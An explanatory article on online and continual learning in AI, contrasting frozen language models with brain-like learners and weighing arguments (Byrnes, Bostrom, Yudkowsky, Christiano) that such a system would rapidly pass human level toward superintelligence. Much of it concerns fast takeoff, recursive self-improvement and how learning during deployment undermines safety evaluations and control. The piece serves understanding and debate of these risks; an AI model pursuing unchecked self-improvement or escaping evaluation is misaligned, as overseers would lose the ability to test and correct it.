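# Online learning and longer training as sources of AI gains beyond human level

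## Training, deployment and learning in use

Online learning is a form of machine learning in which a system updates itself from each new experience, or each small batch of experiences, as it arrives. Animals learn this way. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not. A company trains the model, stops, and then deploys it. Some researchers expect a future AI to learn more like a brain does. They argue that such a system would pass human ability soon after reaching it because it would keep learning.

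### Weights, updates and batches

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. *Teaching AI to learn*, an introductory article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes learning as what happens when the weights change.

The usual method of changing them is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program works out the gradient, meaning how fast the network's error would grow if that weight grew a little. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

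new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A simple network with one weight predicts by multiplying its input by that weight. Suppose the weight is 2, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The network predicts 4, so the squared error is 4. The gradient is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves from 2 to 2.4, the prediction rises to 4.8 and the squared error drops to 1.44. More updates bring the weight close to 3, where the error is zero. Training a large model updates billions of weights at once in this way, with refinements that adapt the step size.

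A single example is a noisy guide to which way the weights should move, so training programs average the gradient over a batch of many examples and update the weights once per batch. Batches for language models have become very large. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a batch size of 100.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than a thousand novels' worth of text. The whole run covered 45 trillion tokens, so the weights changed only about 447,000 times. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's earlier V4-Pro model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches that grew to 94.4 million tokens, which implies at least roughly 350,000 updates.

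Training runs like these have a planned end. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's engineers held the learning rate steady for most of the first 28 trillion tokens, lowered it to a tenth of that value over the next 12 trillion, and kept it there for the last 5 trillion. The low rate keeps the late updates small so that the model's weights stabilize.

### From pretraining to release

A language model's training begins with pretraining on a very large amount of text, most of it written by people. The training program gives the model a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program updates the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "The capital of France is", for example, the update makes "Paris" more likely. This is imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce examples of someone else's behaviour. A chess program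 also learns by imitation when it is trained to predict grandmasters' moves from records of their games.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model produces its own attempts, with no example to copy, and receives a reward for the good ones. If a model tries an algebra problem twenty times and a checking program marks four of the answers correct, the update makes the reasoning in those four attempts more likely in future. For qualities that no program can check, such as politeness, developers base the reward on people's ratings.

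After training, the developer releases the model and its weights stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, where deployment is the period in which a trained model does real work. It gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. If CodeBot's training ends in January, it has no information about a software library released in March, and it can repeat a mistake on a customer's code even after a hundred corrections. The developer may well use those corrections to train a second version, but the first version does not learn from them during deployment.

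A chatbot can recall a user's name from last week without any change to the model's weights. According to Transformer, the product stores facts from past chats in a separate database and adds them to the model's input when they are needed. Adapting to text in the input while the weights stay fixed is called in-context learning.

### Systems with one learning process

A brain has no such boundary between training and use, since both the hippocampus and the neocortex keep changing throughout the animal's daily life. Transformer describes how the two divide the work: the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex adjusts its connections gradually, more like an artificial network.

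The closest well-known counterpart in software is AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from nothing but the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it works. For any position, the network produces a set of move probabilities, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then explores many continuations, guided by those numbers, and returns a better set of move probabilities, *π*. The program picks moves for both sides from *π* until the game ends with an actual result, *z*. Each update changes the weights, *θ*, so as to reduce

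(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises errors in predicting the game's result. The middle term moves the network's initial move probabilities towards those the search produced after looking further ahead, and the last term keeps the weights from growing too large. The updated network then plays the next games. This is self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself. Its main advantage is that the opponent gets stronger at the same rate as the learner.

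AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, trained in rounds, and a new network replaced the best previous one only after beating it by a set margin. AlphaZero dropped the rounds and continually updated a single network as it played.

AlphaZero is an imperfect analogy for a brain. Its algorithm allows learning to continue indefinitely, but the engineers stopped training after 700,000 updates, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, and entered the finished networks in matches against other programs. They also trained a separate copy for each game.

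In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled on the brain, uses AlphaZero as a central example of continual learning, alongside an Atari-playing program and the human brain. Each combines a procedure for choosing the next action with a rule for permanently changing the weights so that later actions turn out better. All three become more competent the longer they run.

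### What counts as continual learning

"Online" describes how often a system updates, while "continual" describes what the updates achieve over its working life, and a system can have one property without the other. A network that updates after every example but loses its old skills is learning online but not continually. The coding company Cursor does the reverse, according to the AI researcher Khurram Javed in an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He says the company gathers data from many users and then makes one update to the model they all share. Javed counts this as continual learning, but an inefficient form of it, because a user who wants to teach the model something particular has to compete with everyone else.

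A fuller definition comes from *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, which opens a 2026 sequence of six posts on the online forum LessWrong. (An LLM agent is a language model equipped to carry out tasks of many steps, usually with software tools.) On this definition an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes lasting updates during deployment. That much is nearly a yes-or-no matter. How effective the agent is at continual learning comes in degrees, and depends on how far it

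- undergoes such updates constantly,
- gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, and
- avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new.

Online learning can update a model's weights, the text it is working from, a bank of stored memories, the program that decides when to call the model, or the tools it can use. A file in which a coding agent keeps lessons from earlier sessions is therefore already an early form of online learning. Very long inputs are also a form of it, though a weaker one than weight changes that last indefinitely.

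The definition does require that some change to the system persists. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction, noting that a model that samples several answers and picks the best may do better on one question, but the system is usually unchanged afterwards.

The survey also shows that the broad usage is recent. Classical research on continual learning trained a network on a series of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier ones, and aimed for good performance on all of them. It assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights store what the network has learned, and that updates are gradient-based. Hou and colleagues argue that none of these assumptions is essential to the goal.

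Other authors reserve "continual learning" for changes to the weights, for different reasons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is concerned with control. An operator can delete a harmful document from a memory bank, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Byrnes is concerned with ability. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes describes "real" continual learning as building new ways of understanding the world, and doubts that any set of notes could do for a 15-year-old what twenty years of experience in a field would do. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who appears with Javed in the Sequoia Capital interview, finds the phrase odd because "all learning is continual."

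This disagreement is partly about terminology and partly about how much new understanding a model can gain from notes and long inputs while its weights stay fixed. The broad definition has the advantage of leaving that factual question open.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* gives a more theoretical definition, which classifies the problem rather than the learner. A problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. Noughts and crosses does not qualify, because a player who has mastered it has nothing left to learn. Sutton and Javed think the real world meets the definition, because it is vastly more complex than any agent in it and an agent must keep adjusting to whichever part it is in.

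### Three causes of improvement

AI may improve from one year to the next for at least three different reasons, which discussions of the future often conflate.

One source of gains beyond human level is more training of the same system, in which the developer keeps the design fixed and makes further updates on more text or more games. A second is learning during use, where the system learns from experience of the work itself, such as a customer's code or a failed experiment. The third is a better design, a change to the architecture or learning algorithm so that the same amount of experience or computing power produces more ability. On a graph of ability against training, more training moves a system along its curve, while a better design puts it on a different curve. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI, belongs to this third category.

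In practice, the effect of longer training is hard to separate from the effects of design changes. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and its successor, V4.1-Flash, on 45 trillion, about 40 per cent more. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the design also changed. The older model began training with full attention, while the newer one started with sparse attention, which uses less computation to relate the parts of a long text to one another. A higher test score for the newer model would therefore be weak evidence of the effect of longer training alone.

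In a brain-like learner, there is almost no distinction between more training and learning during use, because the same algorithm does both. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) illustrates this with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has redesigned their brains or given them new data. It would be hard to say whether they spent the month training or working.

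Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) separates learning from design, at least in principle. It argues that a brain-like AI that had reached human-level understanding could surpass it with more training time and a trivial amount of extra research, and that recursive self-improvement might speed this up but is not needed. The claim still combines training time with research, and the two require different evidence. Whether more training time would be enough depends on how learning curves behave beyond human level, while the amount of extra research needed is an engineering question.

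### Two meanings of "human level"

Human level is fairly easy to define for a single task. People's performance ranges from beginner to best in the world, and in a game like chess, match results place a program on the same scale. A program is superhuman at a task once it reliably outperforms the best people. This doesn't imply skill at other tasks, since the copy of AlphaZero that played superhuman chess, for example, had never learned shogi.

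General work has no such scale. *Foom & Doom 1* sets a demanding test in which an AI must write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. Few people could pass that test alone, and Byrnes has groups of people in mind as well as individuals. A more modest standard would be doing an ordinary professional job as well as the person who holds it. Even then, the result depends on the timing of the comparison, since a new employee does the job better after a year than after a week. A model with fixed weights might match the new employee on the first day and be well behind a year later. Being at human level in general work therefore includes being able to learn the job while in use.

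As of December 2026, AI has for years been far beyond the human range in chess, shogi and Go. Its performance in general work is more uneven. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Yet according to *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, nothing had so far made agents as good at carrying a research project from start to finish as capable people become after years of practice, even though agents collectively accumulate research experience much faster than any one person does. This is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, and it dates from the middle of the year, so it may be out of date in such a fast-moving field.

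## The argument that a learner which reaches human level will soon pass it

Steven Byrnes makes this argument in *Foom & Doom 1*, published in 2025 and updated with a short note in July 2026. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden jump in an AI's ability.) The essay is about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning algorithm resembles the human brain's in its main features. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that it was probably 5 to 25 years away. Once it arrives, he expects a very short takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

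Byrnes does not number the steps, but the argument rests on four premises:

1. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single general-purpose learning algorithm, and engineers could discover one like it.
2. A system with such an algorithm climbs to human-level understanding without copying people's answers, so it can climb further with "more training time" and a trivial amount of extra research.
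3. There is a lot of room above human level, because developers can make the system larger and faster, motivate it better and copy it.
4. Nothing that takes long to fix stands between the system's first impressive results and superintelligence, which Byrnes defines roughly as figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

### The case for the premises

The main evidence for a general learning algorithm is the brain. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, the cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and it starts out random. The design of the whole brain fits in a fairly small genome and changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. People also get much better at steering an unfamiliar remote-controlled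 robot within hours, without a research project to adapt their brains to it. Byrnes thinks a single AI design could teach itself robotics or industrial design in the same way.

The premise about learning without copying people depends on a contrast with language models. In Byrnes's view, language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, but existing human knowledge then naturally limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would instead have to learn from scratch, much as AlphaZero did. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can similarly create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes infers that whatever process brings a system to human-level understanding will also take it further.

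To take the system past human level, developers could add neurons, speed them up, and give it more curiosity about ideas and less interest in status and gossip. They could also run many copies and merge what the copies learn. Byrnes pictures the result as a million fast, telepathic, scaled-up versions of the mathematician John von Neumann.

### How much work and how much time

Byrnes estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first clearly impressive brain-like system from superintelligence. Thirty person-years is fifteen researchers working for two years. He reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, as implying millions of person-years for the same gap.

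*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that AI will take zero to two years to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. Zero is possible because a single training run might cross both thresholds, perhaps in the same week. Byrnes expects training from a random starting state to adult human level to take a couple of weeks. He thinks one gaming graphics chip might be enough, which would mean about a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. These numbers are guesses, and he qualifies several with "I dunno".

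The superintelligence at the end of this period would not know everything. If its training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, it might be unable to answer a question about the subject. But after a day of reading and experimenting, equivalent to months or years for a person, it would understand cryptocurrency better than any human expert. The argument is therefore largely about learning during use. A test on the first day could badly underestimate what the system could do a week later.

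### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom provided the usual framework for these questions in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Neither has a unit of measurement, so the equation is more useful for organising an argument than for calculating anything.

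Byrnes's argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually assume that AI gets harder to improve, but that AI systems will take over the research and increase the effort even faster. Byrnes instead expects AI to stay easy to improve all the way from the first impressive results to superintelligence, so a small team making a constant effort would get there quickly. Self-improvement might then shorten the last part of an already short period. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, the general competence that got it there will have made it excellent at everything else too.

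Bostrom's own argument uses both parts of the ratio, effort and recalcitrance. Once most of the effort comes from the system itself, effort grows in proportion to intelligence. If *I* is intelligence, *c* the effort each unit of intelligence supplies and *R* a constant recalcitrance, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*, and intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also gives reasons why recalcitrance might fall around human level without this feedback. For example, programmers might be missing one key insight, and finding it could take the system directly from below human level to far above it.

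In Bostrom's other example, a hypothetical system understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of TextRunner, a research program that processed 500 million web pages. It thinks faster than an adult but knows much less, so its overall ability is roughly human. Within a few weeks it reads and masters the whole Library of Congress, and becomes at least weakly superintelligent without any change to its algorithm. Bostrom calls this unused stock of material a content overhang. He adds that the system needs enough memory to retain what it reads.

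Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days and moderate if it takes months or years. By that standard, most of Byrnes's range is moderate.

### Yudkowsky's earlier version

An older version of the argument centres on self-improvement. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, whose behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. With *k* at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. For an AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

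If *k* is below one, the gains die out. For example, suppose work *w* yields an improvement of log(*w*), and the AI adds that improvement to its next round of work. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive improvements are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvesting the improvement adds almost nothing. A *k* slightly above one gives steady growth like the world economy's, and a *k* well above one gives an explosion, which is what Yudkowsky expects.

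Parts of the paper also support Byrnes's simpler argument. Yudkowsky sees no reason why intelligence should suddenly become much harder to improve just above the human level. People do mathematics and write programs with brains that evolved for other purposes, and most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

Yudkowsky also considers the objection that humanity's advantage over chimpanzees may be mostly a one-time gain. Language let people accumulate knowledge across millions of minds, and since a species can cross that threshold only once, a better brain might bring no comparable gain. He replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have passed every important threshold already. He adds that people may be only slightly past this one, since they cannot transfer whole skills to each other as AI copies might. This is a reasonable argument that there is room above human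 level, but it gives weaker support for any estimate of how much.

### Whether a better algorithm is waiting

An obvious objection is that if a far more powerful learning algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. *Foom & Doom 1* concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. It offers a few counterexamples, such as wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin, but relies mainly on the brain as proof that a better algorithm is possible.

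Some readers doubt that the brain proves this. One commenter on the essay points out that several quite different neural network designs now match the transformer, the standard design for language models, and none substantially exceeds it. The commenter concludes that most gains come from scale, and that the cortex may well run something like the algorithms engineers already have. If so, there would be no large jump left to discover, and the argument's first premise would fail in the relevant sense. This evidence is weak, though, because networks that share a general approach could also share its limitations.

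A simple algorithm may also take a long time to find. Another commenter estimates that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing such models took many years of research.

### Mixing in imitation

Reaching human level is stronger evidence that a system will soon pass it if the system got there on its own than if it learned from people. A system that got there on its own has already shown that it can discover things, which it will need to do once there are no more capable people to learn from.

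The commenter who proposed the 30-page guide argues that developers would never leave a brain-like system to improve on its own, because almost any kind of AI can combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Developers with an early, inefficient version would train it on the best human data, perhaps using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times as many as GPT-4's training took. The system would become useful sooner, while it was still less capable, and its progress through the human range would be smoother.

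In a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes replies that imitation would hinder learning. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?" and tries to work it out. A reflex that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would make it harder for her to learn. He accepts that predicting what Bob would say is useful, but treats this as a different kind of learning from imitation. The commenter answers that the label doesn't matter as long as data from people helps.

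The commenter's argument is stronger, because any benefit from human data would make human level easier to reach, however the system learns from that data. Another comment applies this to people, whose learning from others might also slow down around human level. A physics student learns three centuries of discoveries in a few years, then spends a career adding a little to them. These points don't rule out going past human level, but they weaken the claim that getting there is most of the work.

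The contrast with language models is also weaker than the argument requires, because their training does not end with imitation. When a program can check answers, as with formal proofs in mathematics, reinforcement learning can reward a model for a solution that no person has written down. Existing human knowledge therefore does not necessarily limit what these models can learn. Byrnes does not expect such training to make language models superintelligent, but he does not argue for this belief in the essay.

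### Whether the easy gains last until human level

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known critic of the sudden-jump view. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the world. What he calls a "slow" takeoff would still be very fast, with world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

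Byrnes recognises that the gains from making a system larger or faster, or from copying it, may be used up by the time it reaches human level. Developers can take these steps well before then, and they will do so to compensate for whatever else the system lacks.

*Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, raises the same problem with the Library of Congress example: how could a system read so fast without having already read most of the internet while learning to read? Similarly, if more hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will probably have bought it earlier.

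This has largely held for language models. By the time a model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro is released, it has already trained on a huge amount of text, and no comparable amount of new text is left for it to learn from. A brain-like learner could be different if it got nothing from text until it understood language. But as one member of the reading group noted, that would leave unexplained why understanding would arrive so suddenly.

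Human evolution may look like an example of such suddenness. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes the intuition that people became vastly more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years, much faster than earlier progress. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that make people so powerful, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful. The post criticises this answer, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky responds that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once people know which measure to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time.

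### The search for a rate-limiter

Byrnes has a more general answer to Christiano. He accepts that any particular source of easy gains might run out before a system reaches human level, but argues that something else must then be limiting the system. For takeoff to be gradual, that obstacle would have to allow impressive results while preventing superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that he cannot see what it could be. He thinks that if researchers did get stuck, they could look for missing tricks in some 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

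This is a good reply to a list of easy gains, but it makes the whole conclusion depend on there being no slow step. Byrnes can't think of one, but that is limited evidence that none exists, and his critics have proposed several.

How soon a learner passes human level may depend on computing efficiency. The commenter who recommended imitation expects early brain-like systems to need perhaps a thousand times more computation than a human lifetime of learning to match top experts. Closing that gap would take time, so someone with a large cluster would have a system that could do much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The same commenter estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one in Go takes 30 to 300 times more computation, an increase that only some budgets could cover.

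Byrnes expects researchers to fix most of the inefficiency early, while the systems are still toys. His July 2026 note addresses the related idea that progress must come from a long series of algorithmic improvements, as many people believe it has for language models. He considers this account of language models somewhat misleading, and attributes whatever truth it has to their reliance on data and computing power, which he does not expect brain-like AGI to share.

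Progress could also be slow if it requires a series of separate discoveries. A second commenter suspects that the brain's algorithm combines many innovations, perhaps twenty, because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful. Researchers who had found half of them might have a system that was very expensive to run, or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker. Byrnes answers that a system missing essential parts would not be impressive. A third commenter supports him with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder working machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

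Byrnes's answer depends on what counts as impressive, and in the discussion he makes clear that he means doing things language models cannot. Language models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a brain-like system now has to be much better to meet that standard, which leaves a shorter distance to superintelligence. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is therefore easier to satisfy, but we can infer less from it about how long such a system would spend below or around human level. And if language models are already doing a large share of human work by then, the world the new system arrives in will differ more from that of 2025 than Byrnes expected.

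Even with no research left to do, the system would still have to learn. Byrnes thinks developers would shorten the training early on, since nobody would wait through a year-long run if a few months of engineering could avoid it. This would work only if the training time is spent on computation. *Superintelligence 6* mentions the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would not speed up progress much because slower processes would soon limit it. Byrnes's test for AGI, building a company to a billion dollars in annual revenue, involves a lot of waiting for customers, suppliers and employees, however fast the AI thinks.

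## How fast people learn, and which limits a brain-like machine would share

How quickly a brain-like machine could learn depends partly on whether it would share the limits that slow human learning. People learn slowly by most measures. A chess master has typically practiced for about ten years, and a child hears millions of words before speaking in full sentences.

### How much people take in and keep

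The best-known estimate of how much people remember comes from Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Landauer put an adult's store of learned information at around 10⁹ bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.)

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the main method. Landauer drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes to days later. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never encountered the material showed how much they had retained. Dividing that amount by the study time gave about two bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime this adds up to a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thinks the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills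 such as riding a bicycle.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements of behaviour and estimated that people process about 10 bits of information per second. A skilled typist, for example, types two words a second. Words average five letters, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A record-breaking blindfold Rubik's cube solver studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the solver took in about 65 bits, or roughly 12 per second. Rates for other activities range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects.

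According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, this rate counts only differences that change the result of the task. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't raise it, because the text is the same. But the senses deliver about 10⁹ bits per second, and the brain might learn from much of that without the person noticing.

Zheng and Meister doubt it. They cite an experiment in which scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes, which reorganised part of the animals' visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a 40-degree range of directions instead of the full 180. Since log₂(180/40) is about 2, even perfect adaptation would have taught them only about two bits. But this is a very simple kind of visual learning, so it is weak evidence of how much a child learns from watching water pour and towers of blocks fall.

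*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about language, with bounds of 0.8 million and 41 million. Word meanings make up 12 million of these bits (40,000 words × 300 dimensions of meaning × one bit per dimension), while grammar takes only about 700 bits. Over 18 years, the total averages 1,900 bits a day, or about one bit for every 30 seconds awake.

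All of this would fit easily into a modern AI system. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion weights, more than a thousand for every bit in Landauer's estimate, so the hard part is extracting the right bits from experience rather than storing them.

### Words heard and tokens read

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, compares the two in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). Children hear between about 100,000 and a million words a month, or 6 million to 60 million by the age of five. A 20-year-old who reads a lot may have met 400 million. Other researchers' figures are similar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cites estimates of 10 to 35 million and 15 to 55 million words by age five, and *The Holistic Storage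 of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million for a person of college age.

V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 80,000 times the number of words the well-read 20-year-old has encountered. At that reader's pace, a person would need more than a million years to get through them.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because it also learns programming, many languages and more facts than any person knows, while people hear words in a setting they can see and touch. A fairer test is to train a model on the same words a child hears.

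In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small language models on transcripts from the homes of 20 young children. In one test, the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A small model averaged 55 per cent when trained on a single family's speech and 67 per cent when trained on all 20 families' speech, about 2.8 million tokens. On a test of everyday knowledge, it stayed at 50 per cent. Most children hear more than 2.8 million words by the age of three, so the models were at a disadvantage. Still, the result suggests that children learn much of what they know about the world from something other than words.

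Frank's 2023 article offers three possible explanations for children's efficiency: evolution gives them a head start, their senses connect words to things, and much of the language they hear comes in conversations they take part in.

Children also become better at learning over time. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary records for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the paper's statistical model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, *κ*. If every hour of speech counted equally, *κ* would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. The estimates for children were between 10.6 and 13.3. With *κ* at 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2¹¹, or about 2,000. Small language models trained on up to 24 million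 words of speech to children had values near 1.

The acceleration has two main candidate causes. Children's brains mature, so their memory and processing speed improve. They also learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they know to work out new ones. A brain-like machine would get the second benefit from its algorithm, but might have the equivalent of a mature brain from the start. Frank's data, which come from parents' reports, cannot separate the two causes.

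### Practice and plateaus

Practice at a single skill usually has diminishing returns. In 1981 the psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that performance on a wide range of tasks follows a power law:

T = B × N^(−α)

Here *T* is the time an attempt takes, *N* is the number of attempts so far, *B* is the time the first attempt took, and *α* sets how fast the person improves. If *α* is 0.3, the time halves with every tenfold increase in attempts. Someone who takes 10 seconds on the first attempt takes 5 seconds on the 10th, 2.5 on the 100th and 1.25 on the 1,000th.

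In 2000 Andrew Heathcote and colleagues challenged this law. They analysed thousands of individual learning curves and found that an exponential usually fitted better:

T = A + B × e^(−cN)

On this curve, each attempt closes the same fraction, set by *c*, of the remaining gap between the person's time and a floor, *A*. *B* is now the initial gap. The power law may come from averaging. If a fast learner and a slow learner both follow exponentials, their average drops steeply while the fast one improves, then gently while the slow one catches up. This average looks like a power law, although neither person follows one.

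The value of longer training depends on which curve learning follows. Under a power law, more practice always helps, but each halving takes ten times as much practice as the one before. Under an exponential, someone who closes half the gap in 100 attempts has closed 99.9 per cent of it after 1,000, and further practice is nearly useless. Neither curve covers a change of method, such as a two-finger typist learning to touch-type, and much of the improvement in complex work may come from such changes.

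Chess gives a better idea of how long complex skills take to learn. In a 2007 study, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked 104 players in Argentina about their practice. Those who had become masters needed about 11,000 hours on average, with a range from about 3,000 to nearly 24,000. Some players had practiced for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

It is unclear why adults stop improving, but lack of storage is an unlikely reason. Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons, could hold at most about 50 terabytes. A person who took in 10 bits per second day and night for a century would collect less than 4 gigabytes. The 50-terabyte limit is about ten thousand times that amount, though it is a big overestimate because most patterns of connections would not make a working brain. Landauer speculated that a large surplus of storage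 lets people recall facts so flexibly.

Lack of time explains more of why people stop improving. At three hours a day, 11,000 hours of practice takes ten years, and few adults have that much time for a new skill. Feedback is also often poor. A manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, while a chess player knows the result of a game within hours. Motivation fades too, and most drivers stop trying to improve once they drive well enough. Sometimes the equipment sets the limit. In a 1959 study by the psychologist Edward Crossman, cigar makers kept getting faster for about two years, until they were close to the top speed of their machines.

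This suggests that many people could improve further with more time and better conditions. The chess players who spent 25,000 hours without becoming masters are evidence against this, because they also had plenty of feedback and were presumably motivated. Something about how they learned held them back in a way that more practice did not fix, and a machine could get stuck in the same way.

### Limits of biology and limits of learning

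Many of the limits on people come from biology. In his 2021 essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes estimates that silicon chips run at roughly ten million times the speed of the brain. People also have only one body, sleep for about a third of their lives and decline with age. They cannot copy what they know directly into another person's brain, so each new chess player has to repeat the hours of practice.

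A machine would escape nearly all of these limits. Its developers could run it on fast chips day and night, copy its weights exactly and connect the copies to as many robots or computers as they could afford. Sleep may be a partial exception. It seems to protect old memories while new ones form, and a machine might need a process that does the same.

It is harder to say whether a machine would share people's inability to think about more than one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although the visual system processes a whole scene in parallel. One explanation they discuss is that brains first evolved to steer a single body towards food, and abstract thought inherited the same design. A machine that closely copied the brain's algorithm might have the same limit, but its developers could run several copies on different problems.

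A brain-like machine would still face the limits of learning itself. Any learner needs evidence, and if two theories predict the same results for every experiment so far, thinking faster will not show which is right. How much evidence a learner needs depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how much it improves per unit of experience. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to be about as sample-efficient as a brain. If so, it would need far fewer than 33 trillion tokens, but it would still need the equivalent of a childhood and an education.

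Ideas also build on earlier ideas. A student needs algebra before calculus, and children use familiar words to work out unfamiliar ones. A hundred copies of a machine could not learn a mathematics textbook by taking one chapter each if every chapter relied on the one before. Faster hardware would shorten every step of this sequence, but extra copies might not help much.

### The lifetime anchor

Biology also provides an estimate of how much computation it takes to train a human-level mind. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, included this "lifetime anchor" in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. As Byrnes's 2021 essay explains, it begins with an estimate that matching a brain takes about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes

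10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Hardware that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would complete 10²⁴ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. Cotra put the cost at around $10 million in 2019.

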